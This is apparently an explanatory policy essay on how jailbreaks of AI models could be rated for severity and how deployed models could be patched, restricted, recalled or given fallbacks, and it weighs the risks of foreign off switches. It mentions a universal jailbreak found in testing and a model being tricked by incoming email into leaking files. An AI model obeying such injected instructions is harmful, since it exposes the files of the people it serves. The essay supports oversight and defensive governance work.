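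A register of deployments would list who runs each licensed copy, which version it is and when it last reported. A developer could use these records to calculate coverage and to tell each customer which machines still need the fix, as in the Heartbleed experiment. Developers could compile most of the register from their contracts and licence servers. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but that database will mostly list products, not every machine that runs them. For an offline site, a register would show only the last known state. It would also omit stolen copies, and an attacker who obtained it would have a list of unpatched targets.

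### Deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough

Technical control doesn't settle when a recall is justified, which was the main dispute in June 2026. A government can't demand a recall for every jailbreak. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing.

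When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only hacking. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
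- **Breadth** is the number of targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

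The sum of the four scores gives a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 4³ = 64 times as serious as a low one. Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack, and its example of CJS-0 is a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

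Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if no patch was likely soon, or if an attacker could combine it with other known jailbreaks. The rule prevents a developer from lowering an inconvenient level at the end, though the developer could still choose low scores at the start.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging program that a vast number of servers used. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over a server by sending it a short piece of text. Imagine a jailbroken model that could find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. With invented scores of 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 2 for ease and 1 for discoverability, the total is

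4 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 7

The flaw endangered much of the internet, but the zero for breadth lowers the total, so assessors might raise the level here. If a model produces the same output today, the capability gain is 0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring then stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

Rating a jailbreak by the capability it adds beyond what attackers can get elsewhere makes sense for deciding how urgently to patch one model, since blocking an answer that is available elsewhere achieves little. But a jailbreak's severity rating can then fall because the world has become more dangerous. If someone releases an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking, the capability gain from jailbreaking every similar hosted model falls, perhaps to zero. Governments would need a separate measure of the total danger.

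The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. The company had found that several weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, so on its own evidence that jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain. The scale may still be sound, but this is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to do the scoring.

CNAS and 0DIN, a Mozilla bug-bounty programme, judge jailbreaks differently. The table shows CNAS's four axes and the parts of the score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*.

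| What it measures | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the attacker gets | Capability gain | Unlocks | Danger of the output |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality | Flexibility across subjects |
| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Not scored |
| Who can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
| Whether it survives long conversations and agents' tasks | No separate axis | Depth | Not scored |
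| Number of models and companies affected | Not scored | Not scored | 40% of the score |

These differences could change the result. A jailbreak that works on every company's models gets 4 of 0DIN's 10 points for that alone. One that works on one company out of five and one model out of ten gets

10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1) = 0.65

The widespread jailbreak might score lower on Anthropic's scale, because an attacker who can get the same help from many models gains less from any one of them. 0DIN's approach is suited to industry-wide warnings and Anthropic's to decisions about a single model.

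Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS scale with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It argues that CVSS gave people a common language but was a poor guide to what to fix first, because it leaves out where the flawed software runs. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A register of deployments could help if it recorded what each copy can do. The article also objects to developers maintaining the scale for their own models and prefers an independent body such as OWASP, a security non-profit. The objection is sound, although the article's author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project.

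The industry has kept the work in-house so far. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers, proposed a rating system in November that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. An agreed scale would still improve on current practice. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of them, but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act.

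CNAS proposes that the US government assess severity itself. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it. Higher ratings would lead to stronger responses, starting with a patch, then broader changes to the safeguards, then identity checks for users, and finally an end to public access. In June 2026, a day of such testing might have shown, before the government ordered anything, whether other models could do the same thing.

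### Certificates and cooperation between countries

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a licence for each use of a model in each jurisdiction. A system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would get a digitally signed certificate only if every score met the threshold for that country and field, so even a very accurate system would fail if it had no reliable off switch. The certificate would expire on a set date, and authorities could revoke it earlier after a serious incident or an unapproved change. A public log would show each revocation to everyone at once.

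Revoking a model's certificate works through the people who check it, such as a hospital's regulator or insurer. The model can still run, so revocation is nearly useless against a criminal who has downloaded it. Certificates also allow for legal differences, since a system could lose its certificate in France and keep it in Japan on the same evidence.

The proposal has no prototype, and its central formula needs revision. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm but approves systems whose scores are high enough, so the rule as written could reject a system because its risk is too low. Higher scores are presumably meant to indicate less risk. Regulators would also have to agree on how to measure "alignment" before they could make a licence depend on it.

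Saparning would let regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators each revoke a certificate independently. This makes a real danger harder to ignore but a mistake more likely. Suppose each of the three wrongly revokes a given certificate in 2% of years, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful revocation in a year is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

If any two had to agree, it would fall to about 0.1%. If each would also act in time in 90% of real emergencies, at least one would act in 99.9% of them, and at least two in 97.2%. Requiring two seems a good trade-off, although in practice all three might rely on the same mistaken report.

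Cooperation between countries has even less to build on. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an exchange of information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses that is open only to member companies. The CNAS process is only for the US government. Ten governments, including the EU, formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and it has run joint tests of models. The network could add a confidential warning channel like the one medical-device regulators use. A useful warning would separate what testers saw from what they suspect and indicate whether a patch exists.

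Such a channel shouldn't depend on one country's budget. In April 2025 the US contract that funds CVE, the numbering system that security teams worldwide use for software flaws, came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it.

### The objection to a foreign off switch

Many buyers don't want any foreign company or government to be able to disable a model they depend on. After the June 2026 suspension, Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and current presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology is "a nation that can be unplugged overnight." Hendrix, who quotes him, adds that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

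A foreign government can benefit from an off switch without using it. If a country's hospitals, tax office and army planners depend on one model, the government that can stop the model has an advantage in trade negotiations. The buyer can't easily check the reason for a recall, because the evidence may be secret, as it was in June. A recall has to be fast to be useful, so a court would usually hear the buyer's complaint after the model had stopped. An army could lose the model in the middle of a war that the vendor's government opposes. The US government accepts this argument for its own agencies in NSPM-11, so it has little ground to call the argument unreasonable when an ally makes it.

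Companies have already cut off customers because of a foreign government's decision. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

The people who control a switch may also abuse it. In 2023 Polish security researchers reported finding code that immobilised trains made by Newag after they had spent time in a competitor's workshop. Newag denies putting the code there.

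Attackers can also take over remote controls. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers broke into the system that managed Viasat's satellite modems and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of them. The attack cut off users in Ukraine and the remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Someone who stole an AI developer's revocation key could likewise stop that developer's models in every hospital at once.

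Officials may also order a recall because they misunderstand the evidence. Willison fears that after months of hearing about models that can "craft cyber attacks," non-technical decision-makers are ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

An off switch could even reduce coverage by driving customers away. In the opening section's invented example, a fix reached 50% of on-premise use and 10% of open-weight use after a month. Suppose remote control raised the on-premise figure to 95%, but a share *x* of those customers moved to open-weight models to avoid it. Coverage of the whole group would be

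0.95 × (1 − *x*) + 0.10 × *x*

This falls below the original 50% once *x* exceeds about 53%. A hospital chain might accept the switch, but most defence ministries could well refuse it.

### The danger of a model nobody can correct

A buyer that rejects all outside control takes on a different risk, because people will keep finding jailbreaks in a model after its release. Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. A ministry whose model never changes therefore becomes easier to attack each year. If the model reads incoming email and can send files, a stranger may be able to trick it into leaking them. The ministry would suffer most, as the English hospitals that hadn't installed Microsoft's patch suffered from WannaCry.

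That is a strong argument for updates but a weaker one for an off switch. A ministry that might lose its own files has good reason to install a patch, and signed updates let it do so without giving the developer power to stop the model. Compulsory recall matters mainly when the danger is to other people, because the holder then has little reason to act. It also matters when the holder is the likely attacker, but a holder with a state's resources might defeat the encryption anyway.

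An off switch is therefore most useful with large numbers of lightly supervised customers and least useful with allied armed forces, which object to it most. Developers could reasonably give the two groups different terms.

### Four compromises

**Restricting without disabling.** The developer could keep the power to restrict a model but not to disable it. After a serious jailbreak, it could add a stricter classifier or cut off the model's internet access while a hospital went on using the model to summarise patients' notes. This resolves much of the conflict between safety and continuity of service. It doesn't settle who decides which uses are too dangerous, and a vendor's government could still make a military model useless by restricting the use the army bought it for.

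**Local keys.** The buyer's own government could run the key server, so that no foreign company could switch off the model on its own. Cloud customers in Europe can already keep their encryption keys outside an American provider's control, but those keys protect the customer's data from the provider. Here the keys would have to protect the developer's weights from the customer, so the developer would need to trust the buyer's government. This design answers the fear of foreign control, but it doesn't help if a model used in one country endangers people in another and the local government won't act. Splitting the power to revoke the keys among the developer, the buyer's government and a third country, with any two able to use it, would help. The buyer could then still lose the model against its will, so defence ministries would probably refuse this arrangement.

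**Agreed fallback models.** A contract could name a weaker model that the customer installs in advance and tests regularly. During the June suspension, Opus 4.8 was the fallback for many customers. A fallback keeps essential work going and makes ordering a recall less frightening. But it may have the same fault as the main model, especially if it comes from the same developer, and a foreign government that can disable the main model may be able to disable the fallback too. A buyer worried about that would want an open-weight fallback, which nobody can recall. The inability to recall it may be acceptable if the model is too weak to be very dangerous.

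**Notice with an emergency exception.** The developer could promise, say, 60 days' notice before any shutdown, except in an emergency. This would protect customers from commercial decisions like the sudden removal of GPT-4o, but the protection depends on who may declare an emergency. A severity scale could set the threshold, for example allowing immediate shutdown only at CJS-4. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks could still be too lenient or give in to its government.

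One answer is to put a time limit on the exception. The developer could suspend the model for 72 hours without anyone else's approval. The suspension would then lapse unless the buyer's government or an agreed outside panel confirmed it. A false alarm would leave the customer without the model for three days, which a hospital with a tested fallback could manage. An army at war might not be able to, so it would probably insist on a copy that only it can switch off.
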